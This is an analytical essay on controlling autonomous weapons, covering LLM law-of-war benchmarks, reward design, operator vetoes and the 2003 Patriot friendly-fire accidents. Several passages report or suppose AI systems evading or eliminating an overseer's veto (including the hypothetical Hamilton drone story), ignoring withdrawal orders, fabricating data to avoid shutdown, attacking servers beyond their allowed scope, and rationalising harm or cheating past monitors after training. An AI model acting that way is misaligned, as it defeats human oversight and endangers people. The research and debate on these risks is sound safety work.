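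In the military version, terrorists have tampered with the software of self-driving vehicles. Army drones land on suspicious convoys, inspect the code, and must use deadly force if and only if it is malicious. The same proof shows that any such drone will fail to judge some convoys correctly.

The theorem is correct but has little bearing on the loitering munition, which has to judge vehicles rather than arbitrary computer programs. It also does not establish how often a machine will fail. Englert and colleagues concede that the troublesome cases "might or might not be rare and artificially construed".

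It also allows for a cautious drone that attacks only when it has found a proof of malice. Such a drone will never attack an innocent convoy, but it will let some malicious ones through. Arkin's governor has the same bias towards holding fire. In the convoy example that bias could lead to deaths, but the drone would have failed to prevent a crime rather than committed one.

Englert and colleagues want governments to ban autonomous weapons. If there is no ban, they recommend that manufacturers supply a computer-checked proof that the software meets its specification. This is consistent with their theorem, because engineers can write a particular program so that its compliance can be proved. Such a proof could show that a governor never permits a strike when one of its prohibitions applies, but not that the prohibitions capture the law or that the camera has detected a surrender.

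### Language models as interpreters of the law

Hand-written rules are weakest where the law depends on context. Large language models might seem to avoid this problem, because if software can read a phrase like "direct part in hostilities" and apply it roughly as a lawyer would, nobody needs to define it beforehand.

In *WARBENCH* (March 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues tested nine models on this kind of task. They wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked each model to plan an operation as the commander. Many involved legal difficulties such as human shields, cultural sites or infrastructure that served both civilians and the military. The compliance score is the share of applicable legal constraints that a model's plans met. The scores date from January and February 2026.

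| Model | Compliance | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 have since succeeded the top three models, so these figures probably understate what the best models can now do. Even in early 2026, reasoning step by step before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points in the five models that could do it, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 94.5 per cent.

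The models' mistakes fit the earlier argument about which rules are hard to write. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of violations, more than attacks on protected sites (27 per cent) or indiscriminate attacks on civilians (19 per cent). The stronger models mostly went wrong on fine judgements of proportionality, while the small ones sometimes authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Models that identified more of the relevant constraints also followed more of them, which suggests that the main problem was failing to identify that a rule applied.

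Li and colleagues conclude that a model's refusals are unrelated to its compliance. Among the top three models, GPT-5.4 Pro did refuse more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but complied less. Across all nine, however, models that refused more also tended to comply more, with a correlation of about 0.7, largely because the small models did little of either. The refusals by region support the paper's conclusion better. The three closed models refused every scenario drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet region, though the violence was comparable. Refusals seem to depend more on how politically sensitive the subject is than on whether the attack is legal.

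For a loitering munition, the small models at the bottom of the table may matter more than those at the top. A munition that has lost its link must run its software on board, and it may have room only for a small model. On a gaming laptop, the three small models took about 27 to 31 seconds to reach a decision. When the researchers compressed them as far as they could, they took 17 to 20 seconds, but compliance fell to between 7.5 and 14.5 per cent. Newer small models may do much better, but the trade-off between speed, size and legal judgement is likely to remain for some time.

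The exact scores are also open to doubt. The three language models that graded the answers were among the nine being tested. They used checklists in which military lawyers had broken proportionality down into specific questions about expected harm and advantage. In a trial on 27 scenarios, models with the checklists agreed with human experts 88.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 71.1 per cent without them. This is decent evidence that experts can make proportionality more precise than its critics suppose. But an individual grader still disagreed with the experts in about one case in nine, so a gap of three or four points between two models means little, even if a majority vote removes some errors.

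The lawyers also had three to five hours to check and annotate each scenario, whereas a munition meets situations that nobody has annotated. Like Arkin's simulated drone, the models did not have to perceive the battlefield themselves, because they read a written account of it. When the researchers replaced 40 per cent of the information with conflicting reports, Claude Opus 4.6's score for tactical quality fell from 0.84 to 0.48 on a scale of 0 to 1. The models tended to pick one report and ignore the contradiction.

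An October 2025 study by Drinkall tested how GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 behave as a crisis develops, using 90 multi-turn simulations set in three regions of the world. All three models chose civilian targets, at rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. Drinkall counted strikes on dual-use targets separately, which is sensible because whether a bridge or power station is a lawful target depends on how the enemy uses it.

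The models also accepted more civilian harm as the crises went on. The average casualty value of their chosen actions rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, an increase that a test of isolated decisions would miss. The rates are now mainly of historical interest because newer versions have replaced all three models. Drinkall does not claim that the rates predict how systems adapted for military use would behave.

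Neither set of scores shows whether a model would do better than an officer. Whether 92 per cent compliance is alarming or impressive depends on how human commanders would handle the same scenarios. The results suggest that replacing hand-written rules with a language model exchanges one difficulty for another, since the model can cope with situations that no programmer listed, but nobody can inspect it line by line to find out which attacks it will allow.

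### Measuring how hard a mission is

If software handles some situations well and others badly, a commander needs to know which are which before launch. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) that aims to measure how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready a system is to perform it. In December 2024, DARPA announced seven contracts, each for a different approach (DARPA, 2024). *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (Keller) describes a 24-month programme in two phases and compares its intended product to technology readiness levels, the scale engineers have used since the 1970s to rate how mature a technology is.

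Arkin is working on one version with DARPA funding. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, he, Wagner and colleagues return to the convoy beside the hospital and propose simulating many variants of it. They would score the proposed use of a weapon under each of the Pentagon's five principles for responsible AI, combining the difficulty of the mission, the capability that the weapon's design and test records suggest, and its behaviour in the simulations. A score of 0 means that the use is illegal, 1 means that it meets the legal minimum, and higher numbers mean percentage improvements on that minimum. Letters mark ethical abilities that go beyond the law, such as A for deliberately reducing civilian harm more than it requires.

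A military lawyer defines what counts as 1 on this scale. The method therefore measures the weapon's performance against a lawyer's judgement, rather than turning proportionality into a formula. This is probably a better division of labour than asking programmers to interpret the law. Much then depends on how the testers combine the results, because a weapon that behaves perfectly in 99 variants and bombs the hospital in the hundredth should not receive a high overall score. The simulator also can't reveal that a weapon tends to attack combine harvesters if the tests don't include one.

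### Rules of engagement as executable clauses

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a legal and technical system for controlling AI agents, including military ones. Planners would write an operation order in the usual format and attach machine-readable clauses to its paragraphs. Each clause states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any required notice. Before an agent acts, a checking component applies the clauses and returns a verdict of allow, deny, or escalate to a named commander.

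This is close to Arkin's governor, with stronger safeguards. The officer who approves the plan signs it cryptographically, and the system records every verdict, so an inquiry could establish who set the limits and which version of the orders applied. For especially serious kinds of attack, several officers' separate checking systems would all have to allow the strike. In a drone or other physical machine, a dedicated chip would enforce the clauses, whatever the rest of the software proposed.

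The worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. Four clauses run on the drone's chip and two more on a network at base. When the terrain cuts the link, the chip keeps applying its four clauses, and the drone's authority to continue the mission expires at limits the plan set in advance. When the link returns, the drone sends its record of verdicts, and any order to stop takes effect.

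Much of the loitering munition's mission would fit this format. The officer's box, the two-hour limit, the class of target and the no-strike zones are all conditions a chip could check, so a jammed munition could not extend its own search. The protection would still depend on accurate inputs. An enemy who can jam a radio link may also be able to falsify satellite navigation, and a munition that is wrong about its own position can leave the box without failing any check.

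Escalating a doubtful case to a commander also requires a working communications link. The designers must decide beforehand whether the weapon should allow or deny an attack in such a case if the link is down. A cautious designer will choose deny, which means the weapon will not attack some lawful targets.

Blycha and colleagues leave the application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper, and their rescue drone does not attack anyone. They have therefore not yet had to write the hardest clause, which would deny any strike that causes excessive civilian harm. Somebody would have to replace "excessive" with a number before that rule could run on a chip.

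## Whether training gives a weapon the objective its designers intended

Engineers who cannot write a rule for what counts as "excessive" might instead train a weapon to judge it. In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and a learning algorithm makes the actions that earn a higher score more likely. This way, nobody has to foresee every situation. But the algorithm uses only the score and the simulator, so the policy it produces can differ from what the designers intended.

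### Three reasons for hitting a harvester

Suppose a trained loitering munition dives at a combine harvester. One possible reason is that the designers wrote the wrong objective. If the simulator gave points for destroying any heavy vehicle, a harvester scored as many points as a gun, and the munition learned to attack both. This is reward hacking, or scoring well on the stated measure in a way the designers did not want. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a hypothetical system meant to suppress enemy forces that measures its success by how little gunfire it detects. It begins attacking construction sites and celebratory fireworks, because silencing them also reduces the noise.

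The designers may also have written the right objective but trained a munition that learned a different one. For example, the simulator might correctly penalise every strike on a civilian vehicle, but only the guns in the training scenes might have a long tube. "Attack guns" and "attack vehicles with a long tube" would then earn identical scores, so training would not favour the first over the second. A munition that learned the second could attack a harvester, which has a long tube for unloading grain. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which a system behaves well in training but pursues a different goal in new conditions.

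Finally, the munition may have learned the right objective, but under conditions that have since changed. Haze, snow or fresh paint on the enemy's guns can alter the camera's readings so that they no longer indicate what they did in training. Engineers call this distribution shift. Colijn and Podar point out that it can get worse as a war goes on, for instance when an army changes its uniforms.

Investigators could start by working out what score the strike on the harvester would have earned in training. If it would have scored well, the objective was wrong, and more training would only make the munition better at the wrong task. If it would have scored badly, they have to look for another cause. More varied training scenes would help a munition that had learned to look for tubes, but if a munition fails in haze, the fix may be an order never to launch it in haze.

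Goal misgeneralisation and distribution shift are hard to tell apart in practice, because a wrongly learned goal also shows up only when conditions change. In simple recognition software, having a different goal and recognising things poorly may even be the same thing. The difference matters more for software that plans ahead, because it can pursue the wrong goal skilfully.

### A toy reward function

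Even the simplest sensible reward contains a moral judgement. Suppose the munition earns 10 points for striking a lawful target, loses p points for striking a civilian vehicle, and earns nothing for holding fire. If the probability that the vehicle is a target is q, a strike earns on average

10q − p(1 − q).

This is above zero when q is greater than p ÷ (p + 10), so a munition that has learned to maximise its score perfectly will fire above that level and hold fire below it. The last column of the table uses the invented figures from earlier: six guns in the box, software that recognises 95 per cent of guns, and a 1 per cent chance of mistaking a civilian vehicle for a gun.

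| Penalty p | Fires when it is more than this sure | Targets that offset one civilian vehicle | Most civilian vehicles in the box before a match no longer justifies firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1 | 569 |
| 50 | 83% | 5 | 113 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 100 | 5 |

The number p therefore sets how much civilian losses weigh against military ones. No law specifies p, or the k in the proportionality formula. A penalty of 1,000 happens to match the ratio in Simpson and Müller's hypothetical weapon, which attacks one noncombatant for every 100 combatants. Raising p further would protect more civilians near the munition, but the munition would also attack fewer of the guns shelling the town. The formula is also crude, because it applies the same penalty to an empty parked car as to a full bus.

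The example also shows how distribution shift can cause harm even when the objective and the camera stay the same. Suppose p is 50 and the designers trained the munition in areas with 30 civilian vehicles, where 95 per cent of its matches were guns and each strike earned 7 points on average. An officer then launches it over a box with 300 civilian vehicles, where only 66 per cent of matches are guns. The munition would hold fire if it had information about the heavier traffic. Without that information, it still treats each match as 95 per cent likely to be a gun, so it fires and loses almost 11 points per strike on average under its own objective.

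### When a veto costs points

Suppose an operator can now veto each strike, and a vetoed strike scores nothing. At 95 per cent confidence and a penalty of 50, each veto lowers the munition's score by 7 points on average. Even if the designers did not intend it, the munition can therefore raise its score by making vetoes less likely, for example by requesting approval when the operator is busy or flying where the radio link is poor.

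A famous story has the same structure. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that hunted anti-aircraft missile sites and needed an operator's approval to attack. The operator sometimes refused, but the drone "got its points by killing that threat", as Verdict quotes Hamilton, so it killed the operator. According to Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*, Hamilton said the trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

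None of this happened. PolitiFact reports that on 2 June the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the talk, corrected its account to say that Hamilton had misspoken and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," Hamilton said, as quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*. The story is not evidence about any actual drone, but it illustrates why penalising one way of escaping a veto may not be enough, because the veto still lowers the drone's score and the drone can escape it in other ways.

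Rewarding the munition for accepting a veto doesn't fully solve the problem either. If a vetoed strike earned the full 10 points, the munition would score higher by proposing to attack buses, which the operator would certainly reject, than by attacking guns, which earns an average of 7. A reward of exactly 7 points would remove both incentives, but the designers would have to calculate the right reward for every level of confidence.

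It would be better to design the munition to treat a veto as evidence that the target is civilian. Suppose the operator vetoes 90 per cent of proposed strikes on civilian vehicles and 10 per cent of those on guns. If the munition put the probability that the target was a gun at 95 per cent before the veto, it should lower that to 68 per cent afterwards. This is below the 83 per cent threshold for attacking, so obeying the veto would not reduce its expected value. But if the initial probability was 99.9 per cent, it should still be 99.1 per cent after the veto, and attacking would still have the higher expected value. The incentive to escape the operator is therefore strongest when the munition assigns a very high probability to a wrong identification, which is also when the operator is most needed.

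These incentives affect only software that can act on them. A munition that only turns a camera image into "dive" or "don't dive" cannot learn to attack a radio tower. Training could produce that behaviour only if the simulator included the operator and the tower, and the software found during training that destroying them raised its score.

### What air-combat researchers reward

Hamilton's drone was imaginary, but researchers publish reward functions for simulated military aircraft. In *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat*, Fu and Yang (2026) trained a reconnaissance drone to cross a 10 km by 10 km area patrolled by five enemy drones. The drone earned points for approaching and reaching its destination. It lost points for entering an enemy's detection range, leaving the permitted airspace or staying under attack too long. It succeeded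 in 88 per cent of 50 test runs.

This reward does not account for civilians, target identification or rules of engagement. That is reasonable for Fu and Yang's purpose, because their drone carries no weapons and cannot hurt anyone.

Work on armed aircraft has similar gaps. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) gives 1,000 points for victory, deducts 1,000 for defeat, and also rewards a good firing position and avoiding missiles. *BVR Sim* (2026), a simulator for combat beyond visual range, offers more reward terms, including missile hits, evasion, speed and survival. Neither has a term for checking what the target is or for sparing bystanders.

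These simulations are fights between two sides, so such terms would have little effect. That is a problem for anyone who wants to use the result elsewhere. If a simulator contains no civilians, the munition never incurs the penalty p, so training produces the same policy whether p is 0, 50 or 1,000, even though a large penalty would look responsible.

The rewards have so many terms because victory comes only at the end of a fight. Software that starts out acting almost at random may rarely win, so it has little to learn from. Researchers therefore use reward shaping, which means adding points for things that usually lead to victory, such as pointing the aircraft's nose at the opponent. This speeds up learning, but each extra term is a guess about what helps, and the software may learn to maximize that term at the expense of the real aim.

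A weapon whose training reward left out civilians could still take them into account if its designers added a separate component, such as Arkin's ethical governor. They would have to add it deliberately, because the trained policy would contain nothing like it.

### Dogfights in the simulator and in the air

The clearest public example of a military AI's training reward producing unwelcome tactics comes from AlphaDogfight, a contest that DARPA ran in 2020 between eight AI systems flying simulated F-16s. The winner, built by Heron Systems, flew straight at its opponent, fired, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. It then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five. According to the Center for Public Integrity, training rules normally forbid pilots to come within 500 feet of each other or to face off directly. These rules prevent accidents,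 but they also reflect a danger in real combat, where a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris.

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), the runner-up's designers, Pope, Ide and colleagues, explain how a reward can lead to such tactics. They describe a simulator that scored the damage an aircraft did by keeping its opponent in a narrow cone ahead of its nose, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. The score had no term for following the training rules.

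Pope and colleagues trained three policies and a fourth that switched between them. They drew on fighter pilots' advice for one of the three and rewarded it for getting behind the opponent. The rewards for the other two ignored the angle of approach, and those policies learned to attack from all sides, including head on. This is good evidence that leaving a term out of the reward can change an aircraft's tactics. However, Pope and colleagues did not build the winning system, so its reward may have been different.

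Whether the winner's tactic counts as reward hacking depends on what DARPA wanted. The contest allowed head-on attacks, so they were a legitimate way to win. But the tactic would be a failure if DARPA wanted a pilot that could fly safely alongside people.

Pope and colleagues also found a small case of distribution shift. When they moved their software to a different type of graphics processor, identical networks with identical inputs gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million. The simulated aircraft acted 50 times a second, so the differences built up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places. Moving to a real battlefield would be a much larger shift, because the simulator had supplied the exact position of both aircraft without sensor noise.

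DARPA later put learned policies in a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the simulations had not included rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure, so the team added them before the live flights. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the team also trained and tested the software on collision avoidance, combat training rules and clear avenues of fire. The project made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot and came within 2,000 feet of it. Safety pilots were on board the X-62A but never had to take over during the dogfights.

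DARPA said that the AI violated none of the training rules, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. The result is encouraging because the designers had noticed what the simulator left out and had apparently corrected it, but 21 flights is a small sample. Even if the software had stayed the same throughout, finding no violations would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 13 per cent of flights, and the engineers kept changing the software. The aircraft also did not have to decide whether its opponent was a lawful target, which is the hardest part of the loitering munition's task.

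### How much of the evidence concerns weapons

Colijn and Podar wrote their white paper in response to the draft text of the Geneva talks, which they think relies too heavily on testing and human oversight. They conclude that "We can't reliably control Autonomous Weapons Systems". To support this, they describe reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation, drift and several other failures, and illustrate most of them with an imaginary battlefield scenario.

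The scenarios vary in how much they assume. Drift requires only software that recognises objects and a war that lasts long enough for those objects to change. In another scenario, a drone attacks a target in a crowded marketplace because its objective leaves out civilian casualties. But Colijn and Podar also imagine a unit that ignores an order to withdraw because the order contradicts its mission to defend, and a surveillance system that invents enemy positions to avoid being shut down for poor performance. Both systems would need to represent their supervisors in some way and plan around them, which software that only recognises vehicles cannot do.

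*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) mentions two recent incidents outside warfare involving agents based on large language models. In one, OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. In the other, a Claude model kept attacking real computer systems after arguing that they were simulated. A weapon run by a similar agent might mistake a real village for a simulated one.

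There seem to be no public figures on how often these failures occur in fielded weapons. Armies rarely publish such records, so the lack of figures doesn't mean that the failures are rare. The evidence from military systems is limited to research on simulated air combat and reports from a few test flights, and the rest is inferred from other software. Other software is reasonable evidence of how the failures arise, because a learning algorithm adjusts a policy to its score whether the points come from hitting guns or from passing a coding test. But it can't reliably show how often weapons would fail, because that depends on the particular reward, simulator and tests.

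Colijn and Podar are therefore right that these failures are possible, but their scenarios can't show that no testing regime could control them. They also want regulators to focus on the classification algorithm rather than the system's outcomes. But the same algorithm can be acceptable in a box with five civilian vehicles and dangerous in one with 300, so rules for the algorithm alone would leave much of the risk unregulated.

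### Keeping the limits out of the reward

One remedy is to put limits outside the reward, where no number of points can outweigh them. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this on the X-62A. Their software continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, such as a turn away from a forbidden area. As long as the manoeuvre would keep the aircraft within its limits with room to spare, the pilot flies freely. As the margin shrinks, the software mixes more of the manoeuvre into the pilot's commands, taking over completely if necessary.

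In five flights, a human pilot deliberately tried to exceed limits on altitude, position and acceleration. The software kept the aircraft within its permitted airspace and altitude, but the measured acceleration slightly exceeded its limit at times because the software's model simplified how the aircraft responds. Singletary and colleagues say a wider margin or a better model could prevent this. The mathematical guarantee still depends on how accurate the model is. They designed the software to supervise AI as well, but in these tests it supervised a person.

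The munition's box and no-strike zones are limits of this kind, and steering into empty ground could serve as its backup manoeuvre. The method helps much less with surrender, because software can measure the distance to a boundary but has no comparable measure of how close a gun crew is to surrendering.

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also keep the mission and the rules apart, but they apply the rules during training. The reward describes only the mission. The rules are written in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. For example, a rule might state that a robot ought to have at least an 85 per cent probability of reaching its goal without entering a hazard. Their algorithm starts with a policy that obeys the rule and improves it one action at a time, considering only changes that leave the policy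 still obeying the rule.

The final policy provably obeys the rule and cannot be improved by any single permitted change. There may still be a better policy that can be reached only by making several changes at once. In a robot world with only six states, letting the algorithm try some changes at random helped it find the best policy, but it still succeeded in at most 42 of 100 runs.

Such a rule could require a probability of at least 99.9 per cent that the munition strikes no civilian vehicle during its two hours. Under the toy reward, ten times as many guns could justify ten times as many civilian losses, but this limit would stay the same. That makes it stricter than proportionality, which allows more harm for a greater advantage. Someone must still choose the 99.9 per cent threshold. The proof also assumes that the designers know how likely each action is to lead to each result, which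 is realistic in a world with six states but not in a war.

Another approach is to teach a machine reasons instead of giving it penalties. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) describes a robot that delivers parcels across a narrow bridge over a river. The robot has rules that link facts to duties. A person who has fallen into the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, and a person standing on the bridge is a reason not to push past. It also ranks these duties for cases where it cannot fulfil both. If the robot ignores a drowning person, a "moral judge" identifies the reason it overlooked, and the robot adds the missing rule.

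As with Arkin's governor, an inspector can read the rules and correct them. In the prototype, though, the judge was a program with fixed rules, so the robot could learn only what somebody had already written down. With this method, the robot also learns a duty after failing to perform it. Failing in a simulator harms no one, but a munition that learned about surrender this way on the battlefield would first have to kill someone who was surrendering.

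### Shaping the reward or adjusting the policy afterwards

Designers can also try to repair the reward, or leave it alone and correct the resulting policy. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, using software that defends a simulated computer network. They deliberately left some important servers out of the original reward. The agent trained on this reward earned the highest reward of any agent, but those servers fared about as badly as they did under an agent that only watched the network.

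The researchers then tried to make the agent protect the servers. In one version, they added a bonus to the reward during training. In the others, they left the trained agent unchanged and combined its choices with those of a second policy, which rated each possible action by how well it protected the servers. The table shows the share of the agent's actions that protected the servers.

| Method | Network of 16 computers | Networks of up to 61 computers | Main drawback |
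|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus during training | About 91% | Falls sharply in the largest networks | Needs retraining whenever priorities change |
| Second policy always in charge | About 100% | About 100% | Large loss of the original reward |
| Second policy takes over when an attacker hits an important server | About 52% | About 51–52% | Reacts only after the damage has begun |

Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that the bonus failed in large networks because the software earned it too rarely among so many possible actions. If so, a penalty that works in a simple simulator might fail in a realistic one, because civilians in danger may also be rare in training compared with everything else a weapon must learn.

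The almost perfect score in the second row is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers built the second policy to prefer protective actions and then measured how often it chose them. This was possible because software can calculate which actions protect a server. A munition would need a program that reliably rates every possible strike by its lawfulness, and building that program would solve most of the problem. The method in the third row takes effect only after a first attack succeeds. A network can often recover from a first attack, but one that hits a bus would kill the passengers.

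### Whether trained principles survive later rewards

Developers now train many language models to follow written principles, and an army might start with such a model and train it further for combat. Khursheed and colleagues tested whether principles survive later training that rewards breaking them. They taught gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, five principles, including avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. Then they rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

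The original model, without the extra principles, answered 8 per cent of such requests harmfully at the start and 82 per cent after 60 training steps. The models trained on the principles had reached 60 per cent by then, but after 120 steps they were about as harmful as the original. Continuing to reward the principles on other requests slowed the change further, but the rate still reached 65 per cent. Khursheed and colleagues also trained a model on principles that left out the rule against harm, and it became harmful about as slowly, so the delay did not come from that rule in particular.

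In 92 per cent of the models' harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for instance because a makeshift knife is "just a small weapon", so the models had not simply lost their principles. The same was true of only 34 per cent of the original model's harmful answers. A monitor could at least look for such arguments in the reasoning.

In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded cheating on programming tasks. The models with principles also learned to cheat, and on one of two tests AI monitors caught fewer of their cheats than of the original model's. Some effects of the earlier training lasted. On written tasks unlike the programming ones, these models still cheated about half as often as the original model, and after the training on harmful requests they lied hardly more than before.

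The study covered one model and rewarded misbehaviour far more directly than a responsible developer would on purpose. Khursheed and colleagues note that in earlier studies, trained character lasted better when later training did not reward the opposite behaviour. A combat simulator without civilians would not reward killing them, so a model's earlier restraint might well survive the training. If the simulator included civilians but set the penalty p too low, it would reward doubtful strikes thousands of times, and the model might learn reasons why its rules did not cover them. An army would therefore need to test the model again after the last round of training, because earlier good results might no longer hold.

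## Whether a human in control changes what the weapon does

When an operator must approve each strike, the weapon's software nominates a target and the operator can only accept or reject it. By then, officers have set the rules of engagement and engineers have trained the software. If training has left the weapon with the wrong objective, how well the operator guards against it depends on how many nominations are wrong and how many of those the operator notices.

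### What a reviewer adds

As an invented example, suppose an area holds 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are lawful targets. The software recognises 95 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 980 vehicles, so it nominates 19 lawful targets and about 10 vehicles that are not. The table compares the results under different reviewers.

| Review | Targets struck | Wrong strikes | Share of strikes that are wrong |
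|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 9.8 | 34% |
| Catches 30% of the errors | 19 | 6.9 | 27% |
| Catches 90% of the errors | 19 | 1.0 | 5% |
| Catches 90% of the errors but also rejects 10% of the real targets | 17.1 | 1.0 | 5% |

All three reviewers count as a human in the loop, yet the careless one lets through seven times as many wrong strikes as the careful ones. In general, the expected number of wrong strikes is

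n × f × (1 − c),

where n is the number of civilian vehicles, f is the share of them that the software wrongly flags, and c is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. Because the terms multiply, other people can achieve the same reduction as the careful reviewer. Engineers could cut the false-alarm rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent, or an officer could choose an area with 98 civilian vehicles instead of 980. Review is also worth more when the software is worse. If the software wrongly flagged 5 per cent of civilian vehicles, the careful reviewer would prevent 44 wrong strikes instead of 9.

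These figures assume a good objective. Suppose the order is to destroy any heavy vehicle, and 200 of the civilian vehicles are lorries and buses. Software that follows this order perfectly will nominate all 200. Even a careful reviewer will approve them all if the job is only to confirm that each vehicle is heavy. A reviewer who may refuse any vehicle that is not a lawful target could reject 180 of them at the same 90 per cent catch rate. Human approval can correct a bad objective only if the reviewer may apply a different standard from the one in the order.

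### The Patriot accidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's inquiry summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer recognises hostile missiles partly by their flight profile and partly by their failure to answer an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. As the Tornado began its descent, its profile matched that of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the battery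 got no answer to its IFF signal. The battery's crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

The board of inquiry found many contributing causes. The criteria programmed into the computer were very broad, based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. The battery could have checked a second, unencrypted IFF signal, but nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and little idea of what else was in the sky. The Army had also trained them to react quickly, engage early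 and trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This makes the accident harder to dismiss as one crew's mistake, because another crew following the same rules could also have fired.

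The second accident happened after commanders tried to add more human control. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes what happened. After the loss of the Tornado, units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until somebody had taken a second look. Then electromagnetic interference made a radar report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant the crews to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired at once. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it.

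Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. A person gave the order that led to the launch, but lacked the understanding of the weapon that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

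### Objective, perception and supervision

| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| **Objective** | Overly broad criteria for a hostile missile, and rules that allowed firing in self-defence at whatever met them | Sound: intercept an incoming ballistic missile |
| **Perception** | Failed IFF, missing codes and a poor picture of the airspace | A false missile track, after which the interceptor's seeker found the jet |
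| **Supervision** | About a minute to decide, by a crew trained to trust the system | An order to prepare that set off an automatic launch |

Blame cannot be divided into percentages for each row, because when several failures must coincide, correcting any one of them can prevent the whole accident. The British board held that a working encrypted IFF would have prevented the Tornado's loss. Narrower criteria might also have prevented it, and a delay probably would have. The Tornado case therefore supports those who stress the objective and those who stress supervision equally well. The F/A-18 case is poor evidence for those who stress the objective, because nothing was wrong with the aim of shooting down a ballistic missile.

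The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, examined why Patriot had suited the war so badly. The system's procedures were largely automatic, which makes sense under a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days it engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare mistake was likely to happen at some point. The two friendly aircraft Patriot engaged by mistake amounted to about one in 20,000 flights, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, points out that they made up 18 per cent of the American batteries' 11 engagements.

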